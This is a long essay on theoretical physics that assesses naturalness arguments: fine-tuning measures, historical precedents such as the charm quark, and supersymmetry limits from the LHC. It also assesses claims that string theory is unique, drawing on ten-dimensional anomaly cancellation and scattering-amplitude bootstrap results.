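In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice proposed a way to put a number on fine tuning. Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025), in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry* (a claim they dispute), give it as

Δ = max |∂ log m_Z² / ∂ log p|

where m_Z is the mass of the Z boson and the maximum runs over all the theory's fundamental constants p. The measure is the percentage by which m_Z² changes when one of those constants changes by 1 percent. Barbieri and Giudice accepted values up to 10.

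For the Higgs mass with a cutoff of 10 TeV, the same kind of measure gives about 490, because a 1 percent change in the cancelling term changes the small remainder by about 490 percent. This figure treats the squared mass in the cancelling term as the fundamental constant. Treating the mass itself as fundamental doubles the result to about 970, although the physics is the same.

The measure can also class a number as unnatural when physicists understand its origin. The proton is about 10¹⁹ times lighter than the Planck energy because the strong force grows slowly as the energy falls, and becomes strong enough to bind quarks only near 1 GeV. The proton's mass therefore depends exponentially on the strength of the force at high energy. At one loop, a 1 percent change in that strength changes the mass by about 44 percent, where 44 is ln(10¹⁹). That sensitivity of 44 would make the proton's mass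 unnatural under a limit of 10. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* counts this result as a failure of the measure, but still defends naturalness itself.

### Where the extra premise enters

The argument so far establishes only a sensitivity, which nobody disputes. To predict new particles at 1 TeV, a physicist must also assume that a delicate cancellation is unlikely, or that a good theory does not contain one.

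Suppose the cancelling term was equally likely to have any value from zero to twice the size of the correction. For a cutoff of 10 TeV, the chance that the remainder would be as small as the measured squared mass is then about 1 in 490. The tuning and the improbability are the same number only because we assumed that all values in the range were equally likely. If the likely values were close to the correction, a small remainder would not be surprising.

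Hossenfelder calls the usual reasoning circular because physicists assume a distribution with a width of about 1 and then conclude that constants should be about 1. A distribution with a width of 10⁻¹⁴ would make constants of 10⁻¹⁴ typical. Calling that second distribution finely tuned requires a probability distribution over probability distributions, and so on without end. Nobody can collect statistics to stop the regress, because there is only one set of laws of nature to observe.

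Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, argues that the probabilities in fine-tuning arguments describe what a reasonable person should believe before seeing the data, and do not require nature to have drawn the constants at random. On this view, fine tuning counts against a theory because a theory that could have fit almost any Higgs mass gets little credit for fitting the measured one.

His example is a falling object. One law makes its distance from the start depend on time and time squared, and a rival law adds a term in time cubed. The rival can fit anything the simpler law can. Yet even without an added preference for simplicity, four measurements that agree with the simpler law favor it by about 120 to 1, because the rival's probability was spread over many outcomes that did not occur.

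The figure of 120 depends on how large the cubic term might have been. Fowlie assumed a spread of 50 metres per second cubed. If the term represents a possible drift in the strength of gravity, which must be tiny, the two laws make nearly the same predictions and the data favor neither. If it represents the fluttering of a sheet of paper, a large spread is reasonable. In both cases the physicist knows something about the effect, but no one has comparable knowledge of the term that cancels the Higgs correction.

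Fowlie is right that the naturalness argument doesn't require the constants of nature to have been drawn at random, and he shows that it can be a reasonable way to reason under uncertainty. But it still depends on a choice of prior beliefs, and a physicist can choose different ones without contradicting the theory or the data. Hossenfelder adds that these comparisons credit supersymmetry for enforcing a cancellation but don't penalize it for the extra assumption that the symmetry exists.

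A second way to supply the premise does not use probability. *Naturalness after LHC8* (2013) describes naturalness as the assumption that there are no special conspiracies between phenomena at very different length scales. According to Profumo's *What Naturalness Measures* (2026), the philosopher Porter Williams developed this idea in 2015 as the autonomy of scales. Physicists can calculate the Moon's orbit without knowing what the electrons in its atoms do, and effective field theory depends on a similar separation. If the Higgs mass depends on a precise balance among constants at far higher energies, that separation seems to fail.

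This is a better argument than the one from probability, because the separation of scales has worked in most of physics. But two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse. Hossenfelder notes that the Moon's orbit is insensitive to what its electrons actually do, whereas the Higgs mass is sensitive to imagined changes in the constants of nature, which do not change. Once experimenters have measured the Higgs mass, theorists can use the Standard Model at LHC energies without knowing anything about the Planck energy.

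*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* treats the autonomy of scales as a reasonable demand but concedes that no one has found a compelling reason why nature must meet it. Chaotic systems in classical physics already violate it, since tiny differences grow into large ones. If the Higgs mass violated it too, the world would be strange and perhaps hard to explain with effective field theory, but not contradictory.

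### The electron and the pion

Defenders of naturalness usually appeal to three earlier cases in which a large correction pointed to new physics. The oldest concerns the energy in the electron's own electric field. In classical physics, a ball of charge of radius r stores an energy of about α/r, in units where energy is the inverse of distance. This exceeds the electron's mass once r is smaller than about 3 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres, which corresponds to an energy scale of 70 MeV. If r were much smaller still, another contribution would have to cancel nearly all of this energy to leave the observed mass. But the classical calculation fails well before 70 MeV, because electron-positron pairs become important at about 1 MeV and reduce the correction to the harmless logarithm above.

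The second case is the mass difference between charged and neutral pions. The electromagnetic field around a charged pion makes it heavier, and Nathaniel Craig's survey *Naturalness* (2022) gives the effect as

m²(π±) − m²(π⁰) = (3α/4π) Λ²

The measured masses are 139.6 and 135.0 MeV, so Λ has to be about 850 MeV. The rho meson, a heavier relative of the pion, appears at 775 MeV and changes the calculation there.

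Neither case was a prediction, though the agreement is impressive. As *Naturalness* acknowledges, physicists already knew about the positron and the rho meson when they noticed that these particles removed the problem. Dardashti and colleagues describe how naturalness gained its standing partly through such reconstructions of past successes. These are legitimate evidence, but it is easy to collect successes in hindsight and overlook small numbers that had no such explanation.

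### The charm quark

The third case was a prediction. A neutral kaon consists of a down quark and a strange antiquark. By exchanging two W bosons, the quarks can turn it into its own antiparticle. Quantum mechanics then produces two mixtures, called K_L and K_S, with very slightly different masses. With only the up, down and strange quarks, and Fermi's interaction cut off at an energy Λ, the relative difference is

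ΔM/M ≈ G_F² f_K² sin²θ Λ² / (6π²)

Here f_K = 114 MeV describes how the quarks bind in the kaon, and θ is the Cabibbo angle, which measures how readily the up quark turns into a strange quark instead of a down quark (sin²θ ≈ 0.05). *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* (2013) calls this perhaps the most compelling historical example and gives the measured difference as 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The formula then limits Λ to about 2 GeV, unless something cancels the excess.

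In 1970 Glashow, Iliopoulos and Maiani proposed a fourth quark, charm, to remove the excess, in what is now called the GIM mechanism. The W boson turns an up quark into the mixture d cos θ + s sin θ of down and strange, and a charm quark into the other mixture, s cos θ − d sin θ. A process that converts a strange quark into a down quark can pass through an up quark, with a factor of sin θ cos θ, or through a charm quark, with a factor of −sin θ cos θ. These contributions would cancel completely if the up and charm quarks had equal masses. Their masses differ, so a remainder is left that depends mainly on the charm quark's mass.

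In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the measured kaon mass difference to estimate the charm quark's mass at about 1.5 GeV. Experimenters discovered charm that November, and *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* gives its mass as 1.2 GeV.

*Naturalness* presents this as the same logic that theorists later applied to the Higgs boson. In *Screams for Explanation*, Hossenfelder also accepted the charm quark as a prediction from naturalness, the only one she knew of. Elsewhere she argues that the prediction worked because of consistency, not naturalness. The theory of the weak force used at the time was not renormalizable and had to break down at some energy. Once the electroweak theory replaced it, anomaly cancellation required another quark.

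She grants that events did not happen in this order, but she gets the actual order wrong by placing Weinberg's theory after the prediction of charm. Weinberg published it in 1967, three years before the GIM paper. The error is less serious than it might seem, because Weinberg's theory covered only leptons, few physicists noticed it before 't Hooft's proof in 1971, and the anomaly argument dates from 1972. Glashow, Iliopoulos and Maiani therefore could not have relied on that argument in 1970, though Gaillard and Lee could have known it in 1974.

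The harder difficulty for her reading is that these consistency arguments do not require charm to appear near 1.5 GeV rather than at 100 GeV. Fermi's theory does become inconsistent, but only near 600 GeV, where it violates unitarity. A theorist who cared only about consistency could have kept three quarks up to that energy and let an unexplained term cancel the excess in the kaon mass difference to about one part in 80,000. Anomaly cancellation does not help either, because it does not depend on particle masses.

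But the naturalness reading is also overstated. In the electroweak theory with only three quarks, the mixture s cos θ − d sin θ has no partner. The Z boson could then turn strange quarks directly into down quarks, and kaons would often decay into a muon and an antimuon. Experiments showed that they almost never do. The charm quark solved this conflict with data, which is a good problem by Hossenfelder's own standard, though not an internal inconsistency.

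Gaillard and Lee also did not have to treat a cancellation as unlikely in the sense used for the Higgs boson. With four quarks, the dependence on Λ disappears and the kaon mass difference becomes a finite function of one unknown mass, which they could fit to a measurement. They did have to assume, as scientists do in nearly every fit, that no other unknown process contributed a large amount of the opposite sign.

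Naturalness therefore deserves some credit for charm. A theorist who knew of three quarks and applied naturalness to Fermi's theory would have been right to look near 2 GeV. The Higgs argument lacks the other support that the charm argument had, because no measurement disagrees with the Standard Model's Higgs mass and no known formula replaces Λ with the mass of a new particle.

### The cosmological constant

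The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a constant energy density of empty space. *Naturalness after LHC8* gives the corresponding energy scale as 2.4 × 10⁻³ eV, equivalent to a distance of about a tenth of a millimetre. Quantum fields contribute to this density by an amount that grows as Λ⁴, where Λ is the cutoff energy, so by the reasoning used for the pion and the kaon, new physics should appear below that energy scale. Experiments have found none. If the cutoff is the Planck energy, the estimated density exceeds the observed value by about 120 orders of magnitude.

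Profumo argues that this failure should not count fully against the autonomy of scales. Without gravity, only differences in energy are observable, so the energy of empty space matters only because it curves spacetime. Theorists have no controlled way to separate high from low energies once gravity becomes a strong quantum force. This defence is fair, but it makes naturalness less useful as a general rule, because its advocates learn where it applies only after it has failed.

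Hossenfelder lists a third failure of naturalness, after the cosmological constant and the Higgs mass. The strong force could violate CP symmetry, but the constant that controls the violation, θ, must be smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. Theorists proposed a new symmetry and a new particle, the axion, to explain why θ is so small. Experiments ruled out the original axion, and physicists are still searching for versions that interact more weakly.

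### Superpartners at the LHC

Supersymmetry was the most popular solution to the Higgs mass problem. It gives each known particle a partner whose spin differs by 1/2, so their loops contribute to the Higgs mass with opposite signs and the terms proportional to Λ² cancel. The remaining contribution is roughly proportional to the difference between the squared masses of the particle and its partner. The mechanism therefore avoids fine tuning only if the partners are light, especially the stops, the partners of the top quark.

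Before the LHC started, theorists expected superpartners at or below about 1 TeV. Constantin and colleagues list the current limits from ATLAS and CMS:

| Superpartner | Excluded up to about |
|---|---|
| Gluinos (partners of gluons) and partners of the light quarks | 2.4 TeV |
| Partners of the top and bottom quarks | 1.3 TeV |
| Partners of the W, Z, photon and Higgs bosons | 1 TeV |

The limits assume simplified models with two or three new particles that decay in one or two ways. In more realistic models the signal spreads over many kinds of events, and gluinos at 1 TeV or stops at 400 GeV can escape detection. Constantin and colleagues therefore call it an oversimplification to say that the LHC has ruled out supersymmetry.

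The measured Higgs mass is a problem for naturalness even without these searches. In the simplest supersymmetric model, the lightest Higgs boson would weigh no more than the Z boson, 91 GeV, before loop corrections. To raise it to 125 GeV, the stops must have an average mass above about 3 TeV or mix strongly with each other, but the model is natural only if the stops are light.

McCullough and colleagues estimate that top-quark partners at 1.2 TeV already imply a cancellation to about 15 percent. If the high-luminosity LHC also finds nothing, the figure will fall to about 5 percent. Many physicists would not find that alarming in another context. Whether it is alarming here depends on the limit for acceptable cancellation, which has changed over time.

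Barbieri and Giudice's limit of 10 is strict. The higgsinos, partners of the Higgs bosons, contribute −2m² to m_Z², where m is their mass. The tuning measure is then 2m²/m_Z², so a limit of 10 requires m below about 200 GeV. Some supporters of supersymmetry now allow 30, which raises the maximum higgsino mass to about 350 GeV. They also apply the limit in a way that lets stops and gluinos weigh several TeV. Wells calls a tuning of 10⁴ high and 10⁶ extreme, and treats only extreme tuning as unacceptable.

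These papers do not all use the same measure of tuning, but the top-quark formula shows how much the mass bound can depend on the tuning limit. A limit of 10 puts new particles below 1.4 TeV, and a limit of a million puts them below about 450 TeV, beyond the reach of any collider under consideration. The unitarity bound also had an adjustable threshold, but changing it moved the Higgs mass limit only from 700 GeV to 1 TeV.

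Other theorists kept supersymmetry and dropped naturalness. In split supersymmetry, the spin-0 partners are extremely heavy and fine tuning keeps one Higgs boson light, while the spin-1/2 partners remain light enough to provide dark matter and help unify the forces. Dropping naturalness did not make the theory inconsistent, as dropping unitarity would have.

### What the defenders want explained

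Peskin still believes in a hierarchy problem, which he calls "not a formal problem", but he does not base it on the size of a cancellation. In the Standard Model, the Higgs field has a nonzero value in empty space because the parameter μ² is negative, and physicists chose that sign to match observation. Peskin wants a mechanism that explains the sign. Supersymmetry appealed to him because it offered one, in which the top quark's strong coupling drives μ² below zero.

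The *Physics Briefing Book* for the 2026 update of Europe's particle physics strategy, by de Blas, Dunford and colleagues (2025), makes the same case with a precedent from superconductivity. Physicists first described superconductors with a formula much like the one for the Higgs field's energy, and they had to fit its constants to data. A later theory derived those constants from the behaviour of pairs of electrons.

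This is a good reason to do research, and Hossenfelder agrees that any better explanation would be progress. But wanting an explanation is no reason to expect it at a particular energy. Peskin's favored models needed new particles by about 1 to 3 TeV only because heavier ones would require fine tuning. Many theorists now say they never really predicted discoveries at the LHC, but Peskin does not play down the result, and writes that physicists "ought to own the reasoning" that led to those models.

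The strategy book relies on naturalness more directly. De Blas and colleagues cite the charm quark as a precedent and describe naturalness as validated in theories from quarks to the cosmos, which is hard to reconcile with the cosmological constant. Their case for future colliders does not depend on this claim, since measuring how the Higgs boson interacts with itself would be worthwhile anyway. They also note that the simplest supersymmetric model predicts the range of stop masses from the measured Higgs mass, which gives experimenters a target independent of naturalness.

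Wells offers the most careful defence, because he lists the premises:

- An ordinary quantum field theory, containing every term its symmetries allow, describes nature just below the Planck energy.
- The values of its constants were assigned at random, with no regard for their effects at low energies.
- Many particles exist beyond those of the Standard Model, some of them nearly as heavy as the Planck energy.

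Given these premises, and a rule that extreme coincidences do not happen, the Higgs boson should be extremely heavy. It weighs 125 GeV, so at least one premise or the rule must be wrong. The argument has the same form as the unitarity argument, in which three statements could not all be true above 1.2 TeV. But in that argument, conservation of probability had overwhelming support, and experiments later confirmed the properties of the W and Z bosons. Here, no experiment supports the random assignment of constants, and no one has seen the heavy particles. Even if all three premises were true, a light Higgs boson would be a coincidence but would not contradict them.

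Profumo argues that physicists nevertheless came to treat naturalness as an objective constraint because it drew authority from a much older belief that simplicity and beauty lead to truth. Ockham's followers grounded that belief in the economy of creation, Kepler in geometry, and Weinberg in a physicist's taste, trained by past successes. Each generation kept the belief but replaced its justification. Modern measures of fine tuning then quantified naturalness, although the result depends on the choice of constants and prior probabilities.

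Profumo acknowledges that a history of this kind cannot show that naturalness is wrong. He also thinks Hossenfelder dismisses too much by treating naturalness as a single aesthetic criterion. It is a mathematical fact that a symmetry protects the electron's mass, and the sensitivity of the Higgs mass to heavy particles is a real feature of quantum field theory. The preference enters when a physicist infers from this sensitivity that a light Higgs boson needs new particles nearby in mass.

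## Testing claims that only one theory is possible: gauge groups in ten dimensions and string theory

Theorists used naturalness to predict roughly where new particles should appear. Some consistency arguments have a much stronger conclusion, that only one theory or a handful of them can exist. The two best examples concern string theory, in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings instead of points, and one of the vibrations is the graviton. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that anomalies rule out nearly every gauge group in a ten-dimensional theory of gravity. In 2025 four theorists argued that the scattering amplitudes of strings follow from a few simple assumptions.

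The fifth step in judging a requirement is to ask which theories were considered at the start and what ruled out the others. In the first example, contradictions ruled them out, but few theories were considered to begin with. In the second, a preference for economy helped rule out the alternatives.

### Hexagons in ten dimensions

At low energies a superstring theory reduces to supergravity, a theory of gravity with supersymmetry. The version with the least supersymmetry in ten dimensions contains the graviton, its partner the gravitino, another particle of spin 1/2, and a field called B, which couples to strings and is similar to the electromagnetic potential. It can also contain gauge bosons, each with a spin-1/2 partner called a gaugino. The number of gauge bosons, n, is the dimension of the gauge group, which is 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 for the Standard Model. If quantum effects are ignored, any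 gauge group is acceptable, as Taylor (2011) explains in *TASI Lectures on Supergravity and String Vacua in Various Dimensions*.

In four dimensions gauge anomalies come from triangle diagrams. In ten they come from hexagons, and all six corners can be gravitons, so gravity itself can be anomalous. Luis Alvarez-Gaumé and Edward Witten had calculated what each type of particle contributes. The purely gravitational part has three kinds of term, built from the curvature R of spacetime:

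| Term | Gravitino | Extra spin-1/2 particle | Gauginos | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tr R⁶ | −495 | −1 | n | n − 496 |
| tr R⁴ tr R² | 225 | −1 | n | n + 224 |
| (tr R²)³ | −63 | −1 | n | n − 64 |

No value of n makes all three sums vanish, so every theory of this type seemed inconsistent. Type IIB, a theory with twice as much supersymmetry, avoids this problem because one more field contributes to its sums. The first sum is −990 − 2 + 992 = 0, and the other two also vanish.

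Green and Schwarz found how the anomalies could cancel by studying an existing string theory with gauge group SO(32). Two bosons can merge into a B particle, which then turns into four other bosons. This process has no loop, but with a suitable coupling it violates the same symmetries as the hexagons and can cancel their anomalies. The cancellation works only if the total anomaly factorizes into one factor for two bosons and another for four. The second and third terms in the table fit into such a product because both contain tr R². The first term does not fit, so its coefficient must be zero, which requires the gauge group to have dimension 496.

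### Why SO(32) and E8 × E8 work

Hexagons with gauge bosons at all six corners give a second condition. Let F be the strength of the gauge field, written as an n × n matrix, and let Tr F⁶ be the sum of the diagonal entries of its sixth power. The anomaly factorizes only if

Tr F⁶ = (1/48) Tr F² Tr F⁴ − (1/14400) (Tr F²)³

For the group SO(N), physicists can also write the field as a smaller N × N matrix, whose trace they denote by a lower-case tr. Antonelli (2015), in *An Analysis of Anomaly Cancellation for Theories in D=10*, derives the relation between the two:

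Tr F⁶ = (N − 32) tr F⁶ + 15 tr F² tr F⁴

The term tr F⁶ spoils the factorization unless N = 32. The 32 is half of 2⁶, where 6 is the number of corners of the hexagon. The 496 in the first condition comes mostly from the gravitino. The two calculations are nearly unrelated, yet SO(32) has dimension 32 · 31/2 = 496, as the first condition requires.

For E8, a group of dimension 248, Tr F⁴ = (Tr F²)²/100 and Tr F⁶ = (Tr F²)³/7200. Substituting the first formula into the right-hand side of the condition gives (1/4800 − 1/14400)(Tr F²)³ = (Tr F²)³/7200, which equals Tr F⁶, as required. The condition also holds for two copies of E8, which have a total dimension of 2 · 248 = 496, but fails for three.

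In the summer of 1984, nobody had a string theory with the group E8 × E8. Within months, David Gross, Jeffrey Harvey, Emil Martinec and Ryan Rohm constructed one and called it the heterotic string. The anomaly calculation had therefore picked out a group before anyone knew of a complete theory that used it. This is a large part of why so many physicists took up string theory in the following years.

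### The exclusion of the last two groups

U(1)⁴⁹⁶ and E8 × U(1)²⁴⁸ also satisfy both conditions. Neither U(1) gauge bosons, such as the photon, nor their gauginos carry charge, so U(1) factors add to the dimension n but contribute nothing to the traces of F. U(1)⁴⁹⁶ meets the second condition because both sides are zero. E8 × U(1)²⁴⁸ has dimension 248 + 248 = 496 and meets the second condition because a single E8 does. Antonelli checked the remaining groups of dimension 496 and concluded that none of them pass.

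These two groups stayed on the list for 26 years, although no one could find a string theory that contained them. Adams, DeWolfe and Taylor (2010), in *String universality in ten dimensions*, showed that they are inconsistent after all. Their argument has three parts:

- The gravitational anomaly is still there, so the theory needs the coupling of B to four gravitons that Green and Schwarz introduced.
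- Supersymmetry requires B to couple to pairs of U(1) gauge bosons too, and B must then change under U(1) gauge transformations.
- The coupling to four gravitons therefore changes as well. In SO(32) or E8 × E8 an anomaly from the hexagons would cancel such a change, but the U(1) bosons do not appear in any hexagon.

A theorist can preserve either the U(1) gauge symmetry or the local form of relativity that gravity needs, but not both. The results needed to derive this contradiction were available in 1984. Physicists had counted the two groups as consistent because they had checked the anomaly polynomial but not how anomaly cancellation interacts with supersymmetry.

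### What string universality assumes

After this exclusion, only four supergravity theories in ten dimensions have no known inconsistency. Two have the gauge groups SO(32) and E8 × E8, and the other two, types IIA and IIB, have more supersymmetry. String theory contains all four. Supergravity is thought to allow at most eleven dimensions, where there is only one theory, and it also arises from string theory. Physicists call this match string universality, meaning that every theory of a given class with no known inconsistency occurs in string theory.

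Taylor notes that the match covers only the list of fields and symmetries and leaves open the constants in a theory's smaller corrections. It also assumes that string theory itself is consistent.

Universality also does not show that string theory is the only way to complete a supergravity at high energies. In *Exotic supergravities and the Swampland*, Montero and Tartaglia (2024) examine two unusual six-dimensional theories as a possible alternative. These theories contain no graviton, but when one dimension is rolled up into a small circle, their fields become those of ordinary five-dimensional supergravity. Montero and Tartaglia find that the first theory would have an exact global symmetry, which many physicists believe quantum gravity forbids. That belief is a conjecture, and the first theory is excluded only if it holds. They could not exclude the second theory even assuming the conjecture,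 although nobody has worked out how its fields would interact.

The starting list is also narrow because it includes only supersymmetric theories, and the strongest results hold only in ten or eleven dimensions. Experiments have found neither superpartners nor extra dimensions. Taylor assumes supersymmetry mainly because it makes gravity and string theory easier to analyse. That is a sensible reason for a research strategy, but it isn't evidence that nature is supersymmetric.

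Without supersymmetry, the gauge group need not have dimension 496, because that number depends on having a gravitino and gauginos. Since 1986 physicists have known of a non-supersymmetric ten-dimensional string theory that lacks both. Its gauge group, SO(16) × SO(16), has dimension 2 · 120 = 240. The theory's anomalies also cancel, though it is unclear whether it has a stable vacuum.

The result weakens more gradually as the number of dimensions falls. Montero and Tartaglia report that, for theories with half the maximum amount of supersymmetry, physicists have established universality in nine and eight dimensions and are close in seven. Adams and colleagues write that physicists have limited knowledge of both the possible string theories and the consistency conditions in four dimensions with little or no supersymmetry. To describe the observed world, a string theorist must also choose a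 shape for the six extra dimensions, and the many possible shapes lead to different particles and forces. The gauge group in ten dimensions, which anomalies determine almost completely, therefore does not determine the one physicists observe in four.

### Why scattering amplitudes must have zeros

In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) start from an amplitude A(s, t) for two particles scattering into two others, where s is again the squared collision energy and t, which is negative in a real collision, measures the deflection. They keep only tree-level processes, those without loops, and use neither supersymmetry nor a fixed number of dimensions.

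Such an amplitude becomes infinite whenever s equals the squared mass μ(n) of a particle that the collision can produce. The level n numbers these masses from the lightest up. Near s = μ(n), the amplitude behaves like R(n, t)/(μ(n) − s). The residue R(n, t) is a polynomial in t whose degree is the highest spin J(n) among the particles at that level.

Gabriele Veneziano wrote down the most famous example in 1968, as a model of the strong force:

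A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Physicists later recognized the formula as the amplitude for open strings, those with two ends. In suitable units the squared masses are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the residue is

R(n, t) = (t + 1)(t + 2) ⋯ (t + n) / n!

It vanishes at t = −1, −2, …, −n. Cheung and colleagues show that zeros of this kind are not special to strings.

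Their argument starts at very high energy and fixed t, where the amplitude takes the form f(t)(−s)^α(t). The exponent α(t) is called the Regge trajectory. In the complex s-plane, the sum of all residues inside a large circle equals an integral of the amplitude around the circle. Enlarging the circle until it takes in one more mass isolates the residue at that level. For large n the result is

R(n, t) ≈ f(t) [μ(n) − μ(n−1)] μ(n)^α(t) sin πα(t)

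The sine vanishes when α(t) is a whole number, so the residue must vanish there too. Unitarity makes R(n, t) a sum of partial waves with no negative coefficients, and such a sum is positive for positive t. The zeros, which Cheung and colleagues call Regge zeros, therefore lie at negative t.

If α(t) falls from 0 to −2.5 as t becomes more negative, it passes −1 and −2, so every residue at a very high level has two Regge zeros. If α(t) falls without limit, there are infinitely many Regge zeros. So far this is a consistency argument that applies to any tree-level amplitude with the assumed behaviour at high energy.

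### From zeros to the Veneziano amplitude

Two further assumptions lead to string theory. The first is ultrasoftness, which means that α(t) decreases steadily to minus infinity as t goes to minus infinity. *Zeta Functions and the Superstring* (2026) states that, as a result, for any power of 1/s there is a range of t in which the amplitude falls at least that fast.

The second assumption, minimal zeros, is that residues have no zeros except Regge zeros. It applies at every level, including the low ones, where the high-energy argument gives the positions of the zeros only approximately.

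Because Regge zeros persist from one level to the next, the ratio R(n, t)/R(n−1, t) is a polynomial in t. By the formula for the residue, α(t) is proportional to the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant. If the ratio grew like a power of t at high levels, α(t) would grow like log t, and would rise instead of falling as t went to minus infinity. Ultrasoftness rules this out, and so excludes an amplitude that D. D. Coon proposed in 1969, which has a logarithmic trajectory of this kind. The remaining possibility is that α(t) is itself a polynomial of some degree d.

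Suppose each Regge zero occurs h times, and the trajectory α grows as the squared mass to the power d. Comparing the product of all these zeros with the high-energy formula shows that the squared mass grows as the spin to the power h. The trajectory must also give the right spin at each mass, α(μ(n)) = J(n), so hd = 1. Both h and d must be 1, which makes the trajectory a straight line and the squared masses evenly spaced, as they are for a string.

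An unknown constant c(n) still multiplies the zeros at each level. Exchanging s and t must leave the amplitude unchanged, and this determines the constants one at a time. At s = −1 and t = −2, nearly all the terms vanish. The poles in s then add up to c(0) − c(1)/2 and the poles in t to c(0)/2, so c(1) = c(0). Srisangyingcharoen (2026), in a review of the argument in *Bootstrapping Fermionic Veneziano Amplitudes from Regge Zeros*, shows that repeating this for t = −3, −4 and so on gives c(n) = c(0)/n!, which gives Veneziano's formula.

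Closed strings are loops whose vibrations include the graviton. For these strings, the zeros occur where α(t) is an even number, and the same reasoning leads to the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude, the closed-string counterpart of Veneziano's. In both cases the result is unique only up to simple prefactors and shifts of the variables, which differ between types of string.

### Extra zeros are not inconsistent

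Neither assumption is a consistency requirement. Ordinary quantum field theories, including those physicists use for the strong and electroweak forces, are not ultrasoft. Ultrasoftness is a hypothesis about what happens at very high energies. Physicists have some reason to expect soft behaviour from quantum gravity, because graviton scattering in general relativity grows with energy and something has to stop that growth. But a much weaker condition than falling faster than every power of the energy would be enough to stop it.

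The assumption of minimal zeros has less support. Cheung and colleagues call it their "least conservative condition" and write that "extra zeros are not inconsistent". They exclude extra zeros because they go beyond what is required. That makes minimal zeros an aesthetic criterion by the definitions used here, and Cheung and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that the assumption defines the "simplest consistent amplitude".

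One of their own examples shows how much the assumption of minimal zeros excludes. Veneziano's amplitude is the integral of u^(−s−1)(1 − u)^(−t−1) over u from 0 to 1. Multiplying the integrand by e^(gu(1−u)), for constant g, leaves the masses and the high-energy behaviour unchanged. The residues still acquire their Regge zeros, but only at high levels. With g = 0.1, the zero that should be at t = −1 is at −1.10 for n = 1, −0.86 for n = 2, −0.97 for n = 3 and −1.02 for n = 4. The assumption rules out these shifts because it requires the exact positions from the first level on, but no argument from high-energy behaviour rules them out.

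The proof also works under a somewhat weaker assumption. Every residue can contain the same extra factor, as can happen when the colliding particles have spin. The extra factor can also vary with the level, provided the number of extra zeros grows much more slowly than the number of Regge zeros. The proof does not cover an amplitude with, for example, one extra zero for every Regge zero.

An earlier argument for the uniqueness of string theory relied on a similar assumption about where the zeros of an amplitude lie. According to Cheung and colleagues, theorists had conjectured that the assumption held universally, but it turned out to fail quite generally. The 2025 argument is better in this respect because some of the zeros are derived and the assumption that there are no others is explicit.

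### Later tests of the assumptions

Several papers from the autumn of 2026 show which of these assumptions matter. Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested a related proposal in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*. An amplitude's low-energy behaviour depends on a series of constants, and the leading one for Veneziano's amplitude is π²/6 ≈ 1.645. Numerical work had suggested that no consistent amplitude with the same masses and certain other constants fixed could have a smaller value. In Wan, Wang and Zhou's own calculations, the gap between the Veneziano value and the lowest allowed one shrank to about 10⁻⁴.

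They then constructed two amplitudes with smaller leading constants than Veneziano's. Both have equally spaced squared masses and satisfy the positivity part of unitarity in four to ten dimensions. In the range where Wan and colleagues prove this, the second amplitude's leading constant is smaller by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and two of its other constants match Veneziano's. This difference is enough to refute the proposal, though a numerical search would hardly have detected it.

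The amplitudes in these counterexamples decrease only as a power of the energy, so they are not ultrasoft. When Wan and colleagues required an exponential decrease instead, Veneziano's amplitude became the unique minimum. A relation between open and closed strings motivates that requirement, so the requirement is not independent of string theory. The counterexamples do not affect the theorem of Cheung and colleagues, which assumes ultrasoftness.

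Srisangyingcharoen applied both assumptions, ultrasoftness and minimal zeros, to the scattering of a spin-0 particle and a spin-1/2 particle. Each type of exchanged particle then has its own straight trajectory, but the ratio of the two slopes remains free. These assumptions are therefore not enough for fermions. To get the superstring amplitude, Srisangyingcharoen also had to assume that the bosons and fermions have the same masses, as supersymmetry would imply.

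Other theorists have tried to avoid assuming minimal zeros. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) replaces that assumption with one of two relations that string amplitudes are known to satisfy, and describes this as "very limited stringy input". But assuming a known property of string amplitudes makes it less surprising that the result is a string amplitude.

Sung (2026), in *Six-point consistency and uniqueness of the Veneziano amplitude*, avoids this by studying processes with six particles in a four-dimensional theory with the maximum amount of supersymmetry. Let M(x, y) be the four-particle amplitude divided by its value in ordinary Yang–Mills theory. Consistency with the six-particle amplitudes then requires

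M(x, y) M(x + y, z) = M(x, y + z) M(y, z)

Any function of the form G(x)G(y)/G(x + y) satisfies this equation, so only the one-variable function G remains to be found. Unitarity sets a minimum spacing between the squared masses, and a further relation from supersymmetry holds only if every spacing equals that minimum, which gives Veneziano's amplitude. Sung assumes a much milder decrease at high energy than ultrasoftness requires and places no limit on the number of zeros or spins.

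In exchange, Sung has to assume maximal supersymmetry and scalar parity, the condition that certain six-particle amplitudes stay the same when the momenta are mirror-reflected. Supersymmetry does not imply scalar parity. Maximal supersymmetry is a stronger assumption than the supersymmetry that experimenters looked for at the LHC. It treats left-handed and right-handed particles alike, so it cannot be an exact symmetry of our world, where W bosons interact only with left-handed particles.

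These premises are not sufficient for gravity. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, derive a similar equation for closed strings and find that it has another solution, with a single mass at which infinitely many spins occur. They have to assume a finite number of spins at the lowest mass to recover the Virasoro–Shapiro amplitude. Cheung and colleagues make the same assumption at every level, arguing on physical grounds that a particle with unlimited spin at one mass would have unlimited size, which conflicts with the principle that interactions are local. This assumption has more independent support than minimal zeros.

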